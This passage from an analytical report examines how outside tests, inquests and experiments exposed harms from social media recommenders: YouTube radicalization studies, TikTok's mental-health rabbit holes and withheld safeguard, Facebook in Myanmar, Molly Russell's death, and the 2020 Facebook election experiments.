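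Another before-and-after study, *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), compared trends in the sharing of YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the January 2019 announcement. Sharing declined on both sites for conspiracy videos that YouTube had demonstrably stopped recommending. On Reddit, however, people shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels as a whole. Some of this increase may be a side effect of the change, if those channels turned to milder conspiracy videos that YouTube still recommended, but the researchers could not rule out other causes.

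### The dispute over radicalization

Critics also made the broader accusation that YouTube's recommendations made people more extreme. Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the site "the Great Radicalizer" in the New York Times in 2018. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, replied that extreme content did not drive more engagement than other content. YouTube also said that it considered more than watch time and recommended videos from across a spectrum of opinion.

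*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, an audit that borrowed Tufekci's phrase, supported the accusation. The researchers trained 100,000 test accounts on videos with different political leanings and recorded what YouTube recommended. The recommendations matched each account's leaning and became increasingly radical, especially for right-leaning accounts. Untrained accounts would not have shown this, because the feedback between viewing and recommendations needs a viewing history to start.

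Studies of real users reached different conclusions. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) tracked what American volunteers watched on YouTube in 2020. Videos from extremist channels made up 0.5% of what they watched, and videos from "alternative" channels, which the researchers considered a possible gateway to extremist ones, made up 3%. YouTube rarely recommended either kind to people who weren't already watching one, and the chance that those people would follow such a recommendation was negligible. Most of the viewing came from people who subscribed to these channels or had followed links from other websites, and who had already scored high on measures of racial or gender resentment.

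On videos from extremist channels, 54.3% of recommendations led to another extremist or alternative video, but these made up 73.8% of the recommendations viewers followed. A test account that picked recommendations at random would have underestimated how often these viewers went on to watch such videos and greatly overestimated how often other viewers did.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. YouTube could recommend many extreme videos to committed viewers while almost never converting new ones, and both sets of results would be correct. The 2020 data can't show how subscribers first found those channels. Some may have found them through a recommendation in 2016 or 2017, when YouTube was still recommending borderline videos freely. The 2019 change also exempted subscribers, so it didn't affect the main group still watching.

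Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024). They had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real users, then switch to following YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the users they had been copying, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of such content. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing the typical user towards extremes in the years after 2019, but it is little evidence about the recommender that Chaslot was measuring in 2017. An average can also hide a different effect on a small share of users, and 0.1% of YouTube's two billion monthly users is two million people.

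### TikTok's promise to break up clusters

TikTok relies on its recommender even more than YouTube does, because its main "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a test with more than 100 automated accounts. According to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, reporters gave each account interests that they did not disclose to TikTok, and the account showed them only by pausing on or rewatching certain videos. Chaslot analysed the results. TikTok fully learned many of the interests in less than two hours and some in under 40 minutes, 9to5Mac reported. The feed of an account with an interest in sadness and depression narrowed until most of it was about those subjects.

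TikTok objected that the accounts did not behave like real users, because people have more varied interests than a bot. The objection was fair, but TikTok's own staff had already seen the problem. In a 2020 safety presentation, employees warned that the app could quickly serve potentially harmful content. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) also quotes an employee who tested the app with a new account. The employee followed several accounts devoted to pain and sadness, reached a "negative" filter bubble after 20 minutes, and felt sadder afterwards despite having been in high spirits. A TikTok spokesman said the lawsuit containing these quotes cherry-picked them and took old documents out of context.

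The Journal tested TikTok again that autumn, this time for videos about eating disorders. Twelve of its accounts posed as 13-year-olds, according to techyes (2021). On December 16, the day before the Journal published, TikTok announced that it was "testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar content", such as videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) explained that one such video might be fine but a cluster of them was not. It gave no release date, list of countries or measure of success. Techyes suggested that the Journal's findings might explain TikTok's plan, and Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed* presented the plan as a response to the Journal's inquiry.

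The public did not learn for more than four years that TikTok had deliberately withheld a safety fix from some users. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a 14-page internal document from March 2023 that is now under a court seal. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* summarizes it. TikTok had kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to measure how the change affected their use of the app. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the document describes the size of the group as "a delicate balance" between safety and measuring the effect on daily users.

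One of these users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of entering the control group. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and almost 10% broke its rules. The review can't show that the new version would have saved him, and TikTok has not published how much that version changed anyone's feed. But the review answers part of the objection to the Journal's test, because a real teenager's feed had become almost as narrow as a bot's.

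TikTok called the experiment routine and said it had since refined its testing. A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, but TikTok did not need 15 million people for this. If 1% of users got long runs of harmful videos and the safeguard reduced this to 0.9%, TikTok would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 150,000 people in each group. The document recommended limiting future control groups to under 1% of users and the tests to seven days, although a week might be too short to see a slow effect. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that the company should also have excluded minors.

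The experiment also created a problem for auditors, who would not have known which accounts lacked the safeguard. If TikTok assigned accounts to the control group at random, an auditor who set up 12 new US accounts in 2022 would have had a 72% chance of getting at least one without it.

### Amnesty International's tests

Amnesty International, the human rights organization, tested TikTok's feed after the promised change. For Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), researchers set up 40 automated accounts as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31 to analyse. Each account scrolled through the For You feed for about an hour a day for ten days. It watched a video twice if the description contained a term from a chosen list and skipped the rest, without liking, searching or following anything.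 The groups differed only in their lists:

| What the accounts rewatched | Share of the US feed matching a mental health term |
| --- | --- |
| Videos matching 150 mental health terms | 40 to 55% at the peak, between days five and eight |
| The same, then only 64 darker terms from halfway | Similar peak, then a decline |
| Mental health and 480 general terms, such as comedy or travel | Under 10% throughout |
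| General terms only | Under 10% throughout |

The decline in the second group probably happened because the accounts had little to watch. For most of them, fewer than 1% of recommendations matched the darker terms, and when the accounts stopped reacting, TikTok no longer had a signal of their interests.

Reviewers also watched a sample of 540 videos and judged 17% of those from the first hour and 44% of those from the tenth to be potentially harmful. Their broad definition included videos that encouraged suicide, but also people speaking about their own depression without romanticizing it, which some viewers find helpful. Amnesty argued that such videos could become harmful in large numbers, so the 44% is better evidence that the feed was narrow than that it was full of dangerous videos.

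The third row of the table supports TikTok's objection to the Journal's test. Accounts with interests in comedy and travel as well as mental health did not fall into a rabbit hole, and most people have some other interests. Still, a teenager in a depressive episode, the kind of user the safeguard was for, may watch little besides mental health videos for a few weeks. Testers who ran accounts by hand and rewatched only sad or mental health videos fell into a rabbit hole even faster. Their US account reached its 20th video in less than three minutes, and from then on 57% of its recommendations were related to mental health issues.

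In 2025, Amnesty International repeated the exercise in France with a different design and published the results in *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole*. A researcher manually ran three accounts as 13-year-olds, watching posts about sadness or mental health twice. All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before showing any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, their feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and in less than three hours all three had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the analysis, pointed out to Northeastern University's news site that the accounts had not liked or shared anything.

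The researchers then copied parts of one account's history onto new automated accounts. Each new account replayed the first 150 to 393 videos, watching each for as long as the original had. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected 201 recommendations without sending TikTok any further signals. They did this twice for each length of history, and ran two more accounts on harmless videos for comparison. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad, and when they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad.

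Amnesty concluded that TikTok was multiplying the sad content. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the comparison isn't quite fair to TikTok. The original account had skipped unrelated videos and watched the sad ones nearly twice through, which gave TikTok a much stronger signal than "4.9%" suggests. A better comparison would be with how many sad videos TikTok recommended to accounts with no such history. Each figure also came from only two accounts, and 10 to 15% of the videos they had watched were missing from the histories TikTok later exported. Videos about self-harm and suicide made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the history, although their share of the recommendations rose as the accounts watched more of them.

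### Whether the 2021 change shows up

In its 2024 risk assessment for EU regulators, TikTok said it had measures to prevent concentrated content about subjects such as sadness, loneliness and hopelessness. In 2025, Amnesty's researchers used three accounts registered as 13-year-olds and found no evidence that TikTok was dispersing such content. The accounts' feeds filled with sad videos in under half an hour.

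This is fairly strong evidence that the problem persisted, but it can't show that the 2021 change did nothing. The share of sad videos in a feed might have fallen from 80% to 50%, for example, which would be an improvement but would still look terrible in a test. The Journal's test and Amnesty's tests in 2023 and 2025 used different countries, account habits and definitions of harmful content, so comparing their results can't show how much TikTok changed. Faddoul and colleagues could measure the change at YouTube because they had happened to start collecting data three months before it. No outsider had run the same test on TikTok on the same schedule before and after December 2021.

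Viewing histories donated by users help address the objection that bots are not people. In December 2025 the Washington Post analysed 14.8 million videos that TikTok had shown to nearly 900 US users. For each mental health video, reporters counted the other mental health videos among the user's previous 50 videos and next 50, then compared the change after watching with the change after skipping. Watching one added 2.2 times as many to the next 50 as skipping one removed, so it took 2.2 skips to undo one viewing. The ratio was 1.3 for cats or politics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025).

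A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system worked. The users were volunteers, and the Post's category included videos about autism and ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), which TikTok had not promised to limit. People who skip a video may also send other signals, such as reading the comments on the next one. But these were real people with ordinary mixtures of interests, and TikTok still made this subject harder for them to leave than others. By then TikTok had added a menu that let users adjust how much they saw of 12 topics, but mental health was not one of them.

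TikTok could settle much of this with its own data. It compared millions of users with and without the safeguard for up to a year, in the same country and at the same time, a far better test than any outsider could run. In August 2026, US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) asked TikTok for the complete results, including how well the change had reduced exposure to repetitive harmful content. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) reported that their letter also asked why minors had been in the control group and gave TikTok until September 1 to respond.

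### When a test led to a change

The time between a published test and a company's response varied a great deal:

| Test | Response | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Callaghan and colleagues on YouTube, 2014 | Fewer borderline recommendations, January 2019 | 4 to 5 years |
| Chaslot on YouTube, 2017 | The same change | 1 to 2 years |
| Wall Street Journal on TikTok, July 2021 | Trial of more varied feeds, December 2021 | 5 months |
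| Amnesty International on TikTok, November 2023 | No new targeted measure that Amnesty could identify by October 2025 | At least 23 months |

The Journal's tests probably sped up TikTok's response. They reached a large audience and used accounts that posed as children, and senators questioned TikTok about rabbit holes at a hearing in October 2021, between the two articles. TikTok's announcement came a day before the second article, though its own staff had warned of the problem in 2020. YouTube's 2019 announcement also came within a day of a press test, years after an academic journal had described the same problem. In both cases, publicity seems to have mattered more than new evidence.

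Amnesty's 2023 test used fewer accounts than the Journal's first test, but it included comparison groups with wider interests, and more than 125,000 people signed the petition that followed. When Amnesty asked TikTok in March 2025 what had changed, the company listed well-being measures, most of which it had already had in 2023. TikTok had no safeguard to point to in July 2021, so the Journal had needed only a few alarming feeds to get a first response. Now that TikTok had one, Amnesty had to show that it was failing, and the data that would prove this belonged to TikTok. Amnesty's remaining option was to ask the European Commission to use the findings in an ongoing investigation of TikTok.

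## Reports of deaths and violence from outside the companies

Some warnings reach a company only after identifiable people have come to harm. Two of the best-documented cases are the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, and the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl from London. The first concerns hatred on Facebook, and the second concerns posts about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest.

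### Warnings about Myanmar

In 2012 about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook was the only site many people used. Religious riots had already killed at least 80 people in June 2012, and posts attacking the Rohingya appeared on Facebook.

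Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) gives dates for the warnings that followed and for the number of reviewers who could read Burmese:

| Date | Warning or event | Burmese-speaking reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker, warns Facebook vice president Elliott Schrage | Unknown |
| March to December 2014 | Researcher Matt Schissler describes hate speech and false rumours to Facebook officials | 1 |
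| July 2014 | Two men die in riots in Mandalay after a false rumour of rape spreads on Facebook and elsewhere | 1 |
| March 2015 | Schissler gives a talk at Facebook's headquarters | 2 |
| May 2015 | David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, gives another | About 4 by the end of the year |
| Late 2016 | The army attacks some ten villages after Rohingya militants raid border posts | Unknown |
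| August 2017 | A second crackdown begins, and about 700,000 Rohingya flee | Unknown |
| April 2018 | Zuckerberg tells US senators that Facebook is hiring dozens more reviewers | 3 in Dublin, others unknown |
| June 2018 | | About 60 |

Callan's warning reached a vice president, so in principle Facebook recognized the problem in 2013. But Schrage referred her to a project for spreading internet access and to two officials, and she said none of them could deal with the problem. After the Mandalay riots, the government briefly blocked Facebook. The company then agreed to check false stories that government officials reported by email. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped arrange the talks, said the officials had to translate the posts into English first.

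Activists and Facebook employees also discussed such problems in a private group. One member reported a photo of an aid worker, shared 229 times, with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook found nothing wrong with it. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the report had covered only the photo, not the caption.

In 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or about 1.8 million for each Burmese-speaking reviewer. By June 2018 it had 18 million users and about 60 reviewers, or 300,000 users for each. Reviewers at the main outsourced site earned at most about $1,000 a month, so wages for 60 would have been at most around $720,000 a year. Facebook made that much profit in less than half an hour in 2017. Contractors' fees and management would have added to the cost, and Burmese speakers were hard to recruit in Manila, where the site began, but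 neither cost nor recruitment explains a delay of several years very well.

The UN set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017, before the worst of the violence. A year later its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). On August 27, 2018, the mission reported that Facebook's response had improved recently but had been "slow and ineffective", according to Silicon Republic. The same day, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, along with dozens of pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed, CyberScoop reported.

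Facebook had also hired BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR worked on the assessment between May and September, and its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) came out that November. *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) acknowledged on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The press treated this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment itself anodyne and contrasted it with the UN's findings.

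Facebook took about four years and seven months after Callan's meeting to reach 60 reviewers. The few it added in 2015 were a partial fix at best.

### Slow moderation and the claim about ranking

Critics accuse Facebook of leaving hateful posts up and of spreading them through its ranking. The evidence that it left them up is strong, and includes the reviewer counts, the dated warnings and Facebook's own admission. In August 2018, when Facebook had about 60 reviewers at work, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims in Myanmar, some of them six years old.

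Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the main case for the second accusation. Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" content inciting violence against the Rohingya and substantially raised the risk of mass violence. This is plausible, because engagement ranking tends to favour posts that provoke people, as Facebook's staff later found in other countries. But the "meaningful social interactions" ranking launched in 2018, so any amplification that contributed to the violence of 2017 came from an earlier version of the feed.

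The army's propaganda is another explanation for how far the hatred spread. UN investigators collecting evidence for trials examined the content and the network behind it in IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). They found that the military had secretly run the campaign in a "systematic and coordinated" way, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. Millions of people followed the army's pages and would have seen many of the posts in a chronological feed too, but ranking could still have carried the posts much further.

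Facebook could use its records to estimate how much its ranking increased the reach of these posts, either by comparing how many people saw them under different rankings or by checking how many views came from recommendations. It has not published such a comparison for Myanmar in 2017. Ranking probably made the problem worse, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. The UN mission also did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it called for an independent examination.

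This distinction affects the choice of fix. Suppose a post has received a share 1 − e^(−t/12) of its eventual views after t hours. Removing it after two days prevents only 2% of the views, while removing it after eight hours prevents about half. Halving the post's reach through ranking also prevents half, without anyone reading it. To do this only for hateful posts, Facebook would have needed software that could identify hate speech in Burmese, but in 2018 its translation tool rendered a call to kill Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Giving less weight to predicted reshares would have worked in any language. Facebook was making ranking changes in Myanmar by spring 2020, more than six years after Callan's warning.

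It is hard to tell how well the additional moderation worked. Facebook (2018) said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year, but a count of removals doesn't show how much remained. An activist quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* saw more moderation errors in the same quarter. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts. Half disappeared during the study, but most of the others stayed up even after the researchers reported them and appealed.

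### Molly Russell

Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm on November 21, 2017. Instagram had known for years that people used it to share content about self-harm. In April 2012 it banned accounts, images and hashtags that glorified self-harm, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012). *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) traces the new rules on eating disorders that Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr introduced in 2012 to an exposé in the Huffington Post.

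Instagram did not rank its feed until 2016, so the 2012 rules dealt mainly with what people posted and searched for. According to Fortune (2019), the Telegraph found in 2018 that Instagram was recommending more self-harm accounts and graphic images to people who liked such accounts.

Instagram made its main rule change only after Molly's father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly in January 2019 about her death and the British government threatened to legislate. On February 7, the day its head, Adam Mosseri, met the health secretary, Instagram banned all graphic images of self-harm. It also said it would stop recommending milder content, such as pictures of healed scars. Mosseri wrote in *Changes We're Making to Do More* (2019) that the company had seen "over the past month" that it was not where it needed to be. In October, Instagram extended the ban to drawings, memes and scenes from films.

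Mosseri (2019) reported in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* that Instagram had removed, hidden or restricted 834,000 items in three months and had found 77% of them before anyone reported them. By spring 2022 that share had reached 98.4%, according to Fortune (2022). The percentage covers only content that Instagram found or users reported, so it would be 98.4% if Instagram's software found 984 posts and users reported another 16, even if nobody noticed 1,000 more.

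#### The inquest

The inquest took place in September 2022, almost five years after Molly's death, partly because the family had trouble getting her data. *A family's battle against the tech giants*, by the family's lawyers at Leigh Day, says that Pinterest handed over its records promptly, while Meta held back more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the hearing. 1COR (2021) reported that the coroner, Andrew Walker, had expressed concern in 2021 that each day of delay could put others at risk.

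The best-known figures are in *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity named after her. In her last six months, Molly liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 (13%, or 11 to 12 a day) were about depression, self-harm or suicide. Campaign Asia reported that police found Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which (7%) had sad or depressive content. Pinterest had emailed her "10 depression pins you might like".

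The 2,100 posts are those she responded to, but Instagram may not have recommended all of them, because she could have found some through searches or accounts she already followed. The 34 accounts are direct evidence of recommendations, but they don't show how many posts she saw from each. Pinterest's email is the clearest example of a recommendation, because the company picked the images and sent them to her.

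Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, told the inquest that it was safe for people to express themselves online and that many of the posts were a cry for help. She apologized, however, for some that had broken Instagram's rules. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

Walker concluded that Molly died while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He also found that algorithms had produced binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He described the content as one contributing cause alongside her illness, which doesn't imply that she would have lived if she had never seen it.

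#### Changes after the inquest

Walker sent the report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government, who had 56 days to reply. Meta's reply, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), mostly lists measures that Instagram had already introduced or was testing. New users under 16 started with the strictest setting for sensitive recommendations, but existing teenagers only got a prompt to choose it. Another feature suggested a different topic to teenagers who had dwelt on one for too long, but they could ignore the suggestion. Meta defended ranking as almost universal on the internet. Ian Russell called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising", according to LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths ‘underwhelming’* (2023).

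Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) is more specific, listing five actions that Pinterest promised to take by the end of 2023, including independent testing of its moderation and new limits on showing depressive content to teenagers. One idea was to stop offering "more like this" when a teenager opened a depressive image. This would change the recommender directly, whereas most of Meta's list dealt with settings, contact from strangers, age checks and parental controls.

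In October 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms, but only in families that use its supervision tools (Broderick, 2026, *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*). The alerts also depend on searches, but *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which about one in three English secondary school pupils had come across such content in the past month. Most of them had never looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds.

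### Why companies respond to cases

Meta's 2021 survey found that more than 8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had, in the previous week, seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. This suggests a much larger problem than one girl's viewing history does, but Meta kept the survey private, and executives could question whether respondents had understood the questions. The posts the girl had seen were much harder to dispute once a coroner had played them in court. A child psychiatrist testified that some of the material had left him unable to sleep.

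A named victim also gives reporters a story and politicians a reason to act. Instagram's ban came on the day of a meeting with a minister, and Facebook's ban on Myanmar's army chief came on the day of a UN report. Publicity probably determined when the companies finished work on these bans, but they must have started earlier, since Instagram had consulted experts and Facebook could hardly have investigated dozens of pages in a day.

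Reports of deaths and violence can put legal pressure on companies that surveys do not. A company that receives a coroner's report must say what it will do and by when, or explain why it will do nothing. Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021, and families have sued over harm to minors and deaths they link to chatbots. A case can also show which part of the product failed. When Pinterest's engineers heard about the "depression pins" email, they knew of a specific message that the company should not send.

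### What case reports miss

Case reports are written only after the harm has happened, and many deaths never produce one. In England and Wales, coroners issued 164 reports on preventing future deaths from suicide in 2021 and 2022, according to Albion Chambers, while authorities registered about 5,000 suicides a year. There was fewer than one report for every 60 deaths, even though both countries have independent coroners and a large national press. In Myanmar, the army was behind much of the propaganda, and in December 2017 the authorities arrested two Reuters journalists who were investigating a massacre of Rohingya men.

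Cases can't provide a rate either. In a hypothetical group of a million teenagers, 10,000 see a great deal of self-harm content. If 50 of these and 990 of the others need hospital treatment for self-harm, the risk is 0.5% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. If 50,000 see the content instead, and 50 of them and 950 of the others need treatment, the risk is 0.1% in both groups. Reporters could find the same 50 cases either way, so telling the two situations apart requires also counting the teenagers who came to no harm. Even the fivefold difference wouldn't prove that the content caused the harm, because teenagers who are already unwell may look for such content or linger on it.

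Pressure to respond to one case can also produce a poor fix. In 2019, researchers warned in The Conversation that a hasty ban could hurt young people who had nowhere else to discuss self-harm, since supportive and dangerous posts often used the same hashtags. Instagram left pictures of healed scars up but stopped recommending them, which was a sensible response to this problem.

A company may also treat a case as a competitor's problem. In October 2026 a coroner in Norfolk said that suicide-related material on TikTok could have influenced the decision of another 14-year-old, Adriana Retyte, to take her own life. EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* reports that she had viewed the material in the week before she died. Walker had not sent his 2022 report to TikTok, but the inquest that led to it was national news.

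### Comparing the two lags

The table gives the lag in months to the first large change in each case:

| Clock starts at | Facebook in Myanmar: about 60 reviewers (June 2018) | Instagram: ban on graphic self-harm images (February 2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 55 (Callan's meeting, November 2013) | 82 (first rules, April 2012) |
| Deaths | 47 (Mandalay, July 2014) | 15 (Molly Russell, November 2017) |
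| International or national attention | 3 (UN mission chairman, March 2018) | About 1 (Ian Russell, January 2019) |

The 82-month figure overstates Instagram's delay in correcting its recommendations, because the 2012 warning was about posts and hashtags, not recommendations. The delay was only a few months if counted from the Telegraph's investigation. Ending the count in February 2019 favors Instagram, however, because Mosseri said that the company could not remove all the images immediately.

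Both companies acted within about three months once a case had drawn wide attention. They differed most in how long they took after people died. Instagram acted 15 months after Molly Russell's death, but for more than a year of that time the public hadn't heard of her. Facebook knew about the Mandalay deaths almost immediately, because the government blocked the site and asked for a meeting, but it still had only about four Burmese-speaking reviewers the following year.

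This difference was partly technical. Instagram could change a rule worldwide and train software on images, which need no translation, while Facebook had to recruit Burmese speakers and handle two incompatible ways of encoding Burmese text. But Facebook had grown to millions of users in Myanmar before solving either problem. The more important reason was probably political. British ministers could threaten a law that would cost Instagram money, and British newspapers kept covering the story in a language its executives read. The people warning Facebook about Myanmar were mostly researchers and volunteers, who could give talks at its headquarters but couldn't penalize it for ignoring them.

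## Independent experiments on whether feeds cause harm and whether fixes work

Political pressure explains only part of the delays. Executives could also reasonably doubt that the feed caused some of the harms. Angry people may seek out angry posts, and an unhappy teenager may spend more time on Instagram because she is unhappy. An experiment can test whether the feed is the cause by giving randomly chosen people a different one. For years only the companies could run large experiments like this, but Facebook let outside academics take part in several around the 2020 US election.

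### The 2020 election experiments

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 academics who worked with Facebook's researchers on studies of the 2020 US election. Facebook invited 14.6 million users to take part, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

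The best-known experiment is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. On Facebook, these users saw almost 50% less uncivil content than the comparison group, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. They also spent much less time on both platforms. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

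A second experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions did not measurably change. Another experiment cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, and it also found no detectable effect on attitudes. Such sources supplied 50.4% of what the median user saw, according to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* from UT Austin's Moody College.

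The team also paid people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The comparison group got $25 for staying off for one week. Among the 19,857 people in the Facebook experiment, staying off the platform for the full six weeks reduced polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

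These results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's political attitudes. Stroud and Tucker drew a similar conclusion in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, but said they did not know why the effect was small. Three months might be too short, or people might get most of their political information elsewhere. Like ordinary A/B tests, the experiments could not detect changes in what parties posted, such as those that Polish and Spanish parties had described to Facebook in 2019.

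### Emergency measures that Facebook switched on and off

During these experiments Facebook was also changing its ordinary feed. Its civic integrity team had prepared 63 emergency measures for the election, which staff called "break the glass" measures. Just Security (2023) published a draft report on them by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. It gives dates for some of the measures:

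| Measure | Launched | Withdrawn | Restored | Withdrawn again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the scores of posts in proportion to the predicted chance that they incite violence | October 26 | December 3 | After January 6 | January 25 |
| Lower the scores of posts by people who repeatedly share misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | January 14 | January 29 |
| Favour news publishers with high quality scores | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 | February 16 |
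| Freeze comments in groups with many hateful or violent ones | October | December 1 | After January 6 | January 29 |
| Stop recommending civic groups | October 20 | Not withdrawn | | |

By early December, Facebook's measures of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, so the company set December 8 as its target for withdrawing the emergency changes. It withdrew at least 34 of the 63. Staff mistakenly switched off three too early, including the comment freeze, and Facebook decided not to restore them because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

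The fall in incitement was a weak reason to end the measures, because it happened while they were running. Facebook could have first withdrawn them for a random 5% of users and checked whether those users began to see more incitement. This test would still have missed some of the danger, since a violent group can recruit from the other 95%.

Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, defended Facebook's withdrawal of the measures. He said the company had turned some off gradually as the warning signs faded, had kept many others until the inauguration, and could not be blamed for an attack that other people planned and carried out. Keeping the measures might not have prevented the January 6 attack, since the first "Stop the Steal" group grew very quickly in early November, when most of them were active. But Facebook restored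 several of them within days of the attack, which suggests that it thought they still had some use.

The measures also seem to have worked against misinformation. Iyer summarizes another study from the 2020 project, in which views of the most widely shared false posts fell to near zero in the two weeks before the election. That study had no comparison group, so other moderation may have caused part of the drop. The change favouring high-quality publishers increased traffic to CNN, NPR and the New York Times, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. Engadget reported that a Facebook spokesman told the Times it had always been "a temporary change".

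The committee's staff thought Facebook had hesitated mainly because it feared angering Republican politicians, and only secondarily because it wanted engagement. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, had proposed a working group on posts that called the election illegitimate. Chakrabarti said Guy Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action".

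### The dispute over the baseline

The emergency measures changed the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison, and their paper did not report this. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tracked views of more than a thousand news outlets in a separate Facebook dataset. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the study period. They argued that readers of the Guess study might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

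Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but a rough calculation suggests the gap would have been smaller without the emergency measures. If the chronological feed's level of untrustworthy content is 100, the algorithmic feed's is 59. If the measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's level by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 78 without them, a gap of 22%. But the drop began 40 days into the 90-day experiment, and allowing for that puts the level at about 68 and the gap at 32%. On either assumption, the algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

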